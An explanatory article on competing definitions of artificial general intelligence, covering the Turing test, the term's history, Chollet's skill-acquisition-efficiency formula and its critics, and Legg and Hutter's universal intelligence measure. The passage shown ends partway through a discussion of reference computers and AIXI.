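# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: skill acquisition, breadth of ability and replacement of human work

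## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose intelligence is as general as a person's, unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess. Researchers have wanted to build one since the 1950s, and several of the largest AI companies name AGI as their goal, but no definition is generally accepted. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said after the release of a new OpenAI model that AGI had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed (Expansión, *La AGI ha llegado*, 2026). Both men had access to the same published test results, and Huang did not define AGI.

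### How the term arose

Researchers were offering tests in place of definitions before the phrase "artificial intelligence" existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with one about a game, because answering the original from the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as when the man played.

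Turing's imitation game can test many abilities, since the interrogator may ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move. It doesn't test physical abilities, because the interrogator can't demand a practical demonstration. Turing also saw that a machine might lose even if it did something that deserves to be called thinking, because its thinking might be very different from a person's. He called this objection very strong and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine did play well. A win would therefore be much stronger evidence that a machine can think than a loss would be that it can't.

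Passing the Turing test has settled little. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman passed a live Turing test competition in 2014 while lacking most human cognitive skills, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed decisively in 2025, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the feat as little noticed.

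The roboticist Rodney Brooks observes that researchers adopted the phrase "artificial intelligence" quickly and without formally defining it. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's pioneers, defined AI as making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, quotes this definition and contrasts it with one associated with John McCarthy, another pioneer, in which AI makes machines do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". That wording is a paraphrase by José Hernández-Orallo, a specialist in the evaluation of AI, and Chollet reports that McCarthy himself expected generality to come from better knowledge bases. The contrast is still useful, because Minsky's definition lets the programmer do any amount of preparation for a task in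 advance, which the second definition rules out.

The earliest reported use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which hardly anyone noticed. In it, Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, argued that fully automated military production would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable. He defined advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable almost anywhere in industry or war where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could "replace human brains" in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle. This definition relied heavily on the replacement of human work, though it also included learning.

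Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, arrived at the same words independently around 2002. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew to be too controversial, and that Legg answered his request for something better. "Strong AI" was already in circulation, but it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel had no great love for the new term. He granted that no real system is ever totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means. (Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected some seventy definitions of it.)

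The book, published in 2005, described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created. Kahn asks what degree is reasonable and which problems count.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the spread of the term "AGI" as a reaction against projects such as Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov. Some researchers felt that their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines. This account is compatible with that of Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time and remembers the term as a slight on everyone with more limited aims. She points out that some of the limited work, such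 as research on games, later helped the whole field.

Companies then adopted the term. Legg put it on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan in 2010. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Meanwhile, the meaning shifted. Robots still failed at doing laundry and turning doorknobs, and Mitchell says that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world, until AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. By September 2026 many people were using the term for machines far beyond human level, or even for conscious ones, as the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

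### Terms from computing and psychology

The present dispute centers on large language models. Engineers train these models on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word in a passage. Doing this well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, which helps explain why the models can handle requests that nobody trained them on.

During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers in response to examples. Inference comes afterwards, when the model works on a request. The numbers normally stay fixed during inference, so whatever the model picks up from a conversation lasts only as long as the surrounding software, called the harness, keeps a record and feeds it back. The harness also carries out the model's actions.

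A benchmark is a set of test problems with known answers or desired outcomes, so anyone can score any system on the same terms. Chollet credits benchmarks with much of the progress in AI but warns that they encourage shortcuts. He gives the example of ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its author, Thomas Evans, could study this type of puzzle beforehand and write the solution method into the code, so in Chollet's view Evans had solved the problems himself. People who design intelligence tests for humans assume that nobody has practiced the problems, which is hard to ensure when testing machines.

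Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. A problem can be new to a program but familiar to its developer, who may have seen hundreds like it and built in what the program needs to solve it. Chollet therefore distinguishes system-centric generalization, which covers situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, which covers only situations new to both the system and its developers.

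Chollet also grades generalization by how far new situations are from earlier ones. An image classifier shows local generalization when, after training on many photographs of cats and dogs, it sorts new ones correctly. A robot that could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would show broad generalization. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything earlier, and in 2019 he found it only in living things. He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalization within the range of human experience, so what he calls general intelligence is general only by a human standard.

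The rest of the vocabulary comes from psychology. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others that seem unrelated, and proposed a single underlying factor, g, to explain the correlation. Raymond Cattell later distinguished fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the abilities people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing.

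The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges abilities in three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and specialized skills and individual test tasks at the bottom. Chollet matches his grades of generalization to these layers and places extreme generalization at the level of g.

Not all psychologists accept the top layer. Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told Scientific American that intelligence tests reflect the values and conditions of their time. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", partly because abilities can work against each other. Her example is young children, who learn quickly and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term.

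Even for those who accept g, it is also difficult to apply to machines, because Spearman found the correlation between abilities in people. An employer who learns that an applicant is good at mathematics can guess the applicant's other abilities with some success, but the same guess about a language model is much less reliable. Kahn describes current models as "jagged", better than most humans at mathematics or factual recall but far behind average people at learning from experience or keeping long-term memories.

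### Definition, operationalization and threshold

A definition states what AGI is. An operationalization is the test or measure used as a proxy for that definition, and a threshold is the result at which a system counts as AGI. People who disagree about AGI often confuse the three.

ARC Prize, the organization behind a series of benchmarks that Chollet created, distinguishes its definition of AGI from its test, which a system can pass without meeting the definition. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its current test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and compares the number of actions it takes with the human median. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the OpenAI model behind the September dispute, took fewer actions than the human median on 96%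 of levels in one set-up. ARC Prize nevertheless did not claim that the model was AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a top score would not prove AGI, and the environments have fixed rules and closed goals that the real world lacks.

Conversely, a threshold can come with hardly any definition of AGI. According to reporting by The Information that Kahn cites, OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft treated AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. This threshold is easy to check, but a very profitable narrow product would meet it.

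For a claim about AGI to be checkable, a definition and its test have to fix five settings between them:

- What they measure. It could be how efficiently a system learns, how well it already performs, or how much human work it can take over. A system might do very well on one of these and badly on another.
- Over which tasks, or the scope. Legg has described AGI informally as an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", which leaves open which things. A 2023 preprint from Google DeepMind grades systems on a scale up to "Superhuman", and even there, as Scientific American notes, the researchers do not specify the tasks or say how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one.
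- Against which people, or the reference class. Candidates include the average adult, the well-educated adult and the best expert in each field. OpenAI's charter says only "humans". ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median among those who completed each level.
- With what help. Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Training can count as help too. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet.
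- How much is enough. "Most" work, in the charter's phrase, is a lower bar than all of it. The level a system reaches is also a separate matter from its generality: a pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models, in Agüera y Arcas's view, were general and barely articulate.

Few definitions specify all five. The charter's wording is fairly definite about what to measure, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* identifies two requirements in it: broad capability across kinds of work, and enough autonomy to do that work without a person directing every step. Anyone applying the charter would still have to choose which humans to compare the system with, list the work and decide what supervision to allow. Two people who accept its wording could make those choices differently and disagree about whether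 the same system is AGI.

Researchers take four positions on how to define AGI. Under the skill-acquisition definition, a system is AGI if it can learn new skills as efficiently as people do. The breadth definition requires human-level performance across a wide range of cognitive abilities, regardless of how the system acquired them. Under the economic definition, a system is AGI if it can do most human work at least as well as people. Other researchers would drop the category because they doubt that "general intelligence" refers to a single property.

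## Intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills

The skill-acquisition definition comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence*. When Chollet wrote it in 2019, AI companies were advertising contests against top human players at Go, StarCraft and Dota 2 as steps toward general intelligence. He thought these contests measured the wrong thing, because they tested how well a system performed one task without limiting how its developers achieved that performance.

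### How developers buy skill

Chess skill is a reasonable sign of general intelligence in people, because they learn the game with abilities that would also let them learn many other things. In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and computing pioneer, listed the abilities people use to play chess, including planning, perception and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a champion program would need them too.

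Deep Blue won at chess by searching through possible moves, without the general abilities people use to learn the game. Its builders learned how to make a chess machine, but according to Chollet, neither the machine nor that knowledge was useful beyond similar board games.

As with ANALOGY, he locates the intelligence in the people who built the machine. They could have gone on to other problems, while the program only records their solution, as ink and paper record a proof. He makes the same point against the old complaint that whenever a machine does something clever, critics of AI deny that it thinks. In his view, this complaint confuses the process of intelligence, which took place in the researchers, with its product. The only single skill that can demonstrate intelligence in a machine is the skill of learning a broad range of new tasks.

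Developers can "buy" performance, as Chollet puts it, by writing knowledge into a program by hand or by supplying training data. To illustrate the use of data, he describes a lookup table that stores situations from a game, each with a good action. For a new situation, the table returns the action stored for the nearest old one. How far it can generalize depends entirely on its rule for what counts as near, and more data doesn't improve that rule. Yet if its developers can generate unlimited data, as they can for any video game, the table will eventually play well, because almost every new situation will be close to a stored one.

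Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top Dota 2 players. It trained on 45,000 years of play, whereas professional players spend less than ten years learning the game, according to the blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days. It also played a restricted version of the game, with only 16 of more than 100 characters. Chollet judged in 2019 that deep learning models closely resembled lookup tables. He accepted that their successors might generalize better, but said that high scores alone could not show this.

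Testing skill is enough when skill is all that anyone wants. If the goal is to build a chess machine, winning at chess is the right measure. A measure of intelligence must also account for what the system knew about the task at the start (its priors) and what relevant information it received while learning (its experience). The task must also demand something new, since a system can do very well on a familiar task without generalizing at all.

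### What counts as new

Chollet grades generalization from local through broad to extreme, according to how new the situations are that a system can handle. He puts programs that don't generalize below local generalization. Two examples are a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible position and a sorting procedure that someone has proved correct, neither of which ever faces any uncertainty.

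Chollet's measure uses the stricter, developer-aware kind of generalization, which in effect treats the developers as part of the system. This is also why he was unimpressed by benchmarks that simply combine many tasks. Developers know the tasks beforehand and can prepare for each one, so a longer list still measures skill prepared in advance.

### Generality on a human scale

To assess how general human intelligence is, Chollet starts with the No Free Lunch theorem, by which any two methods of searching for solutions perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore beat chance only by making assumptions that suit the problems it meets. The problems of our universe are a special subset of all possible problems, and the problems people evolved to handle are a much smaller subset.

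Human abilities have gaps, as one would expect. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a flat surface, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, with difficulty in three, and hardly at all in four. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which also shows up across many different tests, such as running, swimming and climbing, but would not let a person survive on Venus.

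He concluded that general intelligence is a matter of degree. It depends on the scope of tasks, how efficiently a system learns over that scope, and how hard the tasks are to generalize to. He called it "conceptually unsound" to pursue AGI in an absolute sense, and disagreed with attempts, such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, to rate every agent on one scale with no human reference. He argued that the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at present is the one people care about. He saw no reason why machines could not match human intelligence within that scope, or eventually exceed it in efficiency or breadth.

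A fair comparison with people requires some idea of what people start with, and here he separates three kinds of innate priors. Reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, are too specific to the human body to matter. Strategies for learning matter a great deal, but a test shouldn't correct for them because they are the intelligence it is trying to measure. This leaves innate knowledge about the world. For a list of it, Chollet turns to the theory of Core Knowledge from developmental psychology, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* attributes to Elizabeth Spelke. The theory credits people with four systems:

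- Objects. People expect things to hold together as they move, to go on existing, and to affect each other only on contact.
- Agents. People expect some objects to have goals and to pursue them efficiently. Someone who sees one shape following another may infer that the second is fleeing.
- Number. People can represent small quantities, compare them, and add or subtract them.
- Space. People grasp distance, direction and whether one thing is inside another.

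Chollet expects any such list to be short because evolution passes information into genes slowly, and only information that stays useful over very long periods. Humans therefore share most of this knowledge with other primates. He proposes that a test of human-like intelligence should assume these four systems and nothing that people have to learn, which rules out words, arrows and pictures of cats. ARC Prize says it excludes language because a test in English would disadvantage machines without extensive training on text and people who don't know English. Psychologists have not settled the list. Spelke suggests there may be a fifth system, for social partners, in work that the logician Yuri Gurevich quotes in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024).

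### Tasks, systems and skill programs

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalization difficulty. He then quantifies each of these terms.

A task generates situations, scores the responses to them and returns feedback. Chess is a task and a position on the board is a situation. Each task has a threshold, θ, the level of skill at which it counts as solved. The evaluator chooses θ and the task's value, ω, which expresses how much skill at the task matters.

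The intelligent system produces a skill program, and only that program responds to situations. If engineers train a neural network to play a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system, or part of it, and the finished network, with its internal numbers fixed, is the skill program. This formalizes the difference between Deep Blue and its engineers by attributing skill to the program and intelligence to whatever produced it.

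At each training step, the task presents a situation, and the system writes a skill program without having seen the situation. The program responds, the task scores the response and returns feedback, and the system updates itself before the next step. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is a curriculum. It can model both lessons from a teacher and exploration by the learner, since the system's responses may affect what comes next.

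When training ends, the last skill program must handle a new series of situations without the system that wrote it. Its skill is the average total score it would get over many runs of this evaluation. Chollet warns against comparing the evaluation to a child taking an exam, because a child keeps learning during the exam. He separates training from evaluation only to measure how much skill a system has produced by a given moment.

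The remaining tool is algorithmic complexity, written H. The complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed reference computer. A million zeros have very low complexity, since a one-line program can print them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. The relative complexity H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces *a* when given *b* as input. It is close to zero if *b* contains *a*, and about as large as H(a) if *b* has nothing to do with *a*. A solution written as a program is also a string, so relative complexity can express how much of it is still missing.

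### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

Write Sol for the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold on a task, and IS₀ for the intelligent system before training. Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

If the solution has a complexity of 100 bits and someone who had the untrained system would still need 80 bits to write it down, P is 0.2. Knowledge irrelevant to the task hardly raises P, so a system could contain an encyclopedia and still have priors near zero for a task about mazes.

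Experience adds up, over the steps of training, the relevant information in each step that the system did not already have. ISₜ is the system at step *t*, and dataₜ is what it receives then:

E = Σₜ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

Noise adds nothing to E because it contains no information about the solution. Repetition also adds nothing if the system took in the information the first time. If a fast learner absorbs all it needs from a curriculum in ten steps and a slow learner needs a hundred, Chollet counts ten steps of experience for the first and a hundred for the second. A slow enough learner can therefore have an E above 1, because information it has not yet absorbed counts again each time it appears.

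The third quantity, generalization difficulty, is less intuitive. It uses TrainSol, the shortest program that would have done as well as possible on the situations in training:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

GD runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 when the simplest program that fits the training situations also passes the evaluation, perhaps with help from what the system started with. It is high when that program would need a great deal of rewriting. (This is the developer-aware version. Chollet also gives a system-centric one, which leaves out IS₀.)

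He illustrates the idea with points on a line. A system is trained on two points, one at −0.75 labeled "false" and one at 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if greater than zero". The system is then tested on a point at −0.1 whose correct label is "true", and the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

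The example also shows how a system can end up with more of the solution than TrainSol contains, because the training data held useful information that the shortest rule left out. Chollet admits that keeping this information runs against Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, but argues that being ready for the future requires a longer rule. He remarks that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way of getting candy would not be well educated.

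His wording here can mislead. He introduces GD as the fraction of the solution's complexity that the training solution "explains", but his formula gives the fraction left unexplained. The formula must be right, because he goes on to say that a task has zero difficulty when the training solution is already good enough. He makes the opposite slip with priors. He correctly introduces P as the part that the starting system explains, then describes it as the length of the program still needed, which is the unexplained part.

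### The formula, with an example

A system's intelligence over a scope is an average across the tasks in it:

I = average over tasks of { ω × θ × Σ [ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ] }

The sum runs over the successful curricula, those after which the system reaches the threshold, and p(C) is the probability of each curriculum. P + E is all the relevant information the system has had, both at the start and during training. Chollet describes the result as the rate at which a learner turns that information into new skills at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty. A second version of the formula replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill the system could reach on each task.

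In an invented example, systems A and B reach the same threshold on the same task, and each has only one possible curriculum, which always succeeds.

| System | Priors P | Experience E | Difficulty GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An ordinary benchmark would give A and B the same score. Under Chollet's formula, A scores eight times as high as B on this task, although both received the same amount of experience, because B started with most of the solution. That increased the denominator and left B less to work out.

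That second effect follows from the definitions. B's starting system leaves a fraction 1 − P of the solution missing, which is 0.3. GD measures the fraction still missing once the training solution is also available, and adding that solution can't increase the fraction by more than a small technical constant. So GD can't exceed about 1 − P. Even if B had needed no experience, its ratio could not have risen above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so it could not have caught up with A. If A had reached the threshold in only half of its training runs, the probabilities of its successful curricula would add up to 0.5 and its score would drop to 0.4.

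A system that starts with the whole solution to a task has a P of 1 and a GD of about 0, so it scores zero on that task however well it performs. Chollet intends this result, and by his measure Deep Blue should get no credit for playing chess.

However, the same rule would also give a chess grandmaster measured from today a score of about zero, because the grandmaster has nothing left to learn to reach that threshold. The same person measured from childhood might score very well. The result therefore depends on when the measurer decides that learning began. For a language model, this choice determines whether its training text counts as priors or as experience, which is disputed.

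### From a measure of intelligence to a definition of AGI

The 2019 paper does not define a threshold for AGI. Chollet wrote that many definitions of intelligence may be valid in different contexts, that his was not the "one true" definition, and that he was not trying to win broad agreement. He wanted a definition that would point research in a useful direction and support better tests.

Later descriptions go further, with the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presenting the paper as a new definition of AGI, as a system that can efficiently acquire skills and solve problems it was not designed or trained for. When announcing the launch of its competition, ARC Prize had similarly described general intelligence as a system able to acquire new skills efficiently, without saying how efficiently. On its page about the benchmarks, ARC Prize sets a threshold by defining AGI as a system that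 can "match the learning efficiency of humans". It then quotes Chollet's definition of intelligence as the more formal statement of the same idea.

Chollet's definition describes a quantity that comes in degrees, while ARC Prize's specifies the human level on that scale. This step is fairly natural, since the paper had already recommended measuring machines against people. But applying ARC Prize's definition strictly would require calculating the formula for humans too, over the same tasks and with an estimate of their prior knowledge.

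ARC Prize also uses the definition to reject the economic one. It says that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because developers with unlimited data or prior knowledge can give a system each skill separately. This objection holds only if AGI is supposed to be a kind of intelligence. Someone who wants to know when machines will be able to do most jobs has no reason to care how the machines acquired the ability.

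A machine that could learn any assigned task as fast as a person would also meet ARC Prize's definition, even if it never began anything unasked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, points out that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals and leaves open whether doing tasks on request is enough. Chollet's formalism supports this reading, because he assumes that the system aims to write good skill programs and does not try to model why it would.

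The same paper also raises the concern that the definition may be so narrow that it measures only aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle. This objection applies more to the ARC benchmarks than to the formula, which does not refer to puzzles.

### Objections to the formalism

#### Nobody can compute H

Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but finds the mathematics unconvincing. His plainest objection is that H is uncomputable, so no program can return the complexity of an arbitrary string, or even estimate it to within a fixed margin. If a program could make such estimates, subtracting the margin from them would give a computable lower bound on H that grows without limit. This would contradict a known theorem that any computable lower bound on H never exceeds some constant.

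Legg and Hutter, whose own measure of intelligence also relies on algorithmic complexity, concede the point in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) but say that H can be approximated. Both can be true because a search that finds shorter and shorter programs for a string gives better upper limits on its complexity, but there is no general way to know how much shorter the shortest program is.

All three of Chollet's quantities depend on H, and GD also depends on finding the shortest program that solves a task. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* calls this "completely uncalculateable", so nobody can use the formula to calculate a score for a real machine or person.

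Chollet suggests that researchers optimize a computable approximation of the formula. He recommends a much simpler procedure for comparing two systems. Researchers choose tasks that both systems can learn, fix a level of skill that both can reach, and see which one needs less experience to reach it. The systems should start with roughly the same knowledge, because measuring prior knowledge in full is impractical.

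This is sensible, but it leaves most of the formalism unused. In particular, it does not measure generalization difficulty. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that his own benchmark did not quantify this either, and he hoped to estimate it from how well people did on each puzzle.

#### The answer depends on the reference computer

The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the programming language. Chollet notes that changing the language alters this length by no more than a constant. Gurevich replies that the constant can be as large as one likes. If someone tosses a coin a million times and then adds to the language a short command that prints the results, the shortest program for that string shrinks from about a million bits to almost nothing.

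A large constant added to both the numerator and the denominator of a ratio such as GD can outweigh the other terms. Gurevich gives an example in which the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 100, so GD is 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million bits greater, GD becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost exactly 1. The same task, with the same learner, is then rated as the hardest kind instead of the easiest.

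The same shift would change the invented comparison between A and B. If the solution has a complexity of 100 bits and the new language adds a million bits throughout, A's ratio becomes about 20,000 and B's about 10,000, so A's lead shrinks from eightfold to twofold.

Such a language is contrived, and Gurevich grants that everyone could in principle use a single language with as little built-in information as possible. But somebody would have to choose it, and a language with convenient commands for geometry, for example, would make geometric solutions look simple. Gurevich adds that Chollet proves no theorems with algorithmic complexity. He regards it as a compact notation and a source of inspiration, and doesn't think the approach depends on it. That seems fair, since neither the argument about gaining skill through prior knowledge or training data nor the practical advice on comparing systems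 requires it.

#### Someone has to choose the values

Chollet acknowledges that the weights ω are subjective. A measure of human-like intelligence should give high values to tasks that matter to people and none to tasks that don't. Even among human tasks, the weights can decide which system ranks higher, for example when one learns spatial puzzles efficiently and another learns board games efficiently. The formula also doesn't specify how to average over a scope that may contain infinitely many tasks. Chollet first defines ω as the value of reaching the threshold but later describes ω × θ in the same terms, a small inconsistency that may count the threshold twice.

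He answers the charge of subjectivity by arguing that there is no neutral alternative. People would not recognize a system as intelligent if its abilities had no overlap with their own.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, raises a related difficulty about thresholds. One student may learn quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slow down, while another starts slowly but is faster over the last 10%. It isn't obvious which student is more intelligent. Chollet's definition gives an answer for any threshold, but no reason to choose one threshold over another.

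#### The formula leaves out computation

Chollet's formula would give equal ratings to two systems that use the same information, even if one finds a solution almost at once and the other must first test billions of candidate programs. He deliberately left out computing, along with time, energy and the risks a learner takes while gathering experience. In 2019 he considered efficiency with information the most useful target for research, and he invited others to add other kinds of efficiency to the definition, for instance as a penalty term.

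*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's benchmarks, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. The survey treats this as support for his framework, but it compares cost with performance, and cost is one of the things his formula omits.

ARC Prize has since dealt with the problem in two ways. It publishes the cost of a run next to the score, for example listing Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at $26,000. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced that benchmark, also combines data, time, computing and risk into one number, the count of actions. Fewer actions do mean less data and less exposure to danger, but the count is a poor measure of computing because a system can think for a long time between actions.

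#### What does the model describe?

Chen also argues that the definition conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". Many studies find that children are better learners than adults, so the definition would imply that intelligence declines with age, and hardly anyone uses the word that way. Chen is wrong to say that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, since Chollet objected that unlimited data lets developers raise a system's skill without making it better at learning. The point about children is harder to dismiss, because adults often learn quickly by drawing on what they already know, and Chollet's formula counts relevant prior knowledge against them.

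Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, about the definition. Valiant agreed that Chollet has a model and asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. He thought the everyday meaning of intelligence is too broad for anyone to claim that a model fits it well, and that anyone proposing a model should say which important phenomenon it captures.

Chollet partly answers this question in the 2019 paper, where he offers his definition as a guide for research and says that it does not capture every facet of intelligence. The question is harder for ARC Prize to answer, because it describes its benchmarks as the only ones that measure progress toward general intelligence.

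## Other definitions based on adaptation

Twelve years before Chollet's paper, Legg and Hutter published a formula for intelligence that makes no reference to humans. Their paper, *Universal Intelligence*, discusses a sample of the roughly seventy definitions they had collected. Minsky had called intelligence "the ability to solve hard problems". Other definitions required success in many different environments, and a few, including Ray Kurzweil's and Pei Wang's, required a system to work with limited resources. Legg and Hutter kept the goals and the range of environments, left out the limit on resources, and defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

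Doing well in a wide range of situations requires adaptation. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

### Reward across all computable environments

The formula uses the setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing how many come up heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent would eventually notice and change its guess.

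An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, adds up its expected rewards over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ [ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) ], for every μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a program could compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
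- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, including what it earns while still learning.
- K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity in bits, the quantity Chollet writes as H.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Two agents can rank differently depending on how long they run. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in each cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36, but by 1,000 cycles the second is ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want a free parameter for patience in their definition, so they cap the total reward and let each environment determine how much early reward matters.

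The environments need weights because there are infinitely many of them, and they cannot all have equal shares. Legg and Hutter justify favoring simple ones with Occam's razor. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, people say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simple explanations.

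An environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024, so the simple one counts 128 times as much. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0625 across the two, while an agent that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. There are many more complex environments than simple ones, but all the weights add up to no more than 1, and Legg and Hutter expect the shortest programs to contribute by far the most.

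In Legg and Hutter's measure, an environment's complexity is distinct from its difficulty, because an extremely intricate environment can still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Difficulty affects their measure only through the reward an agent fails to earn, whereas Chollet's formula has a separate term for it.

Deep Blue also scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, although they, unlike Chollet, give it full credit for its chess. Chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude learner would outscore it, such as one that only keeps a table of the rewards its actions have brought and usually repeats the best action.

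Prior knowledge lowers a system's score under Chollet's formula, whereas under Legg and Hutter's, an agent that starts with the right knowledge collects reward sooner. So does a fast learner, and Υ does not distinguish between them. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying that if a machine could solve a huge range of problems, they would not care if it did so by consulting an impossibly large table of precomputed answers. Chollet treats a lookup table as the standard example of skill without intelligence.

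### The choice of reference computer

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A more damaging objection is that, even if the razor is accepted, what counts as simple depends on the choice of programming language. In a language with a short command for the second environment above, the two complexities might be swapped. The agent that was perfect in that environment would then get 0.125 from the pair and the other agent less than 0.0005, which reverses their order.

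Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that using a different reference computer could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided the computer was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the effect can be large. It studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but by construction it has the highest possible Υ if it uses the same reference computer as the measure.

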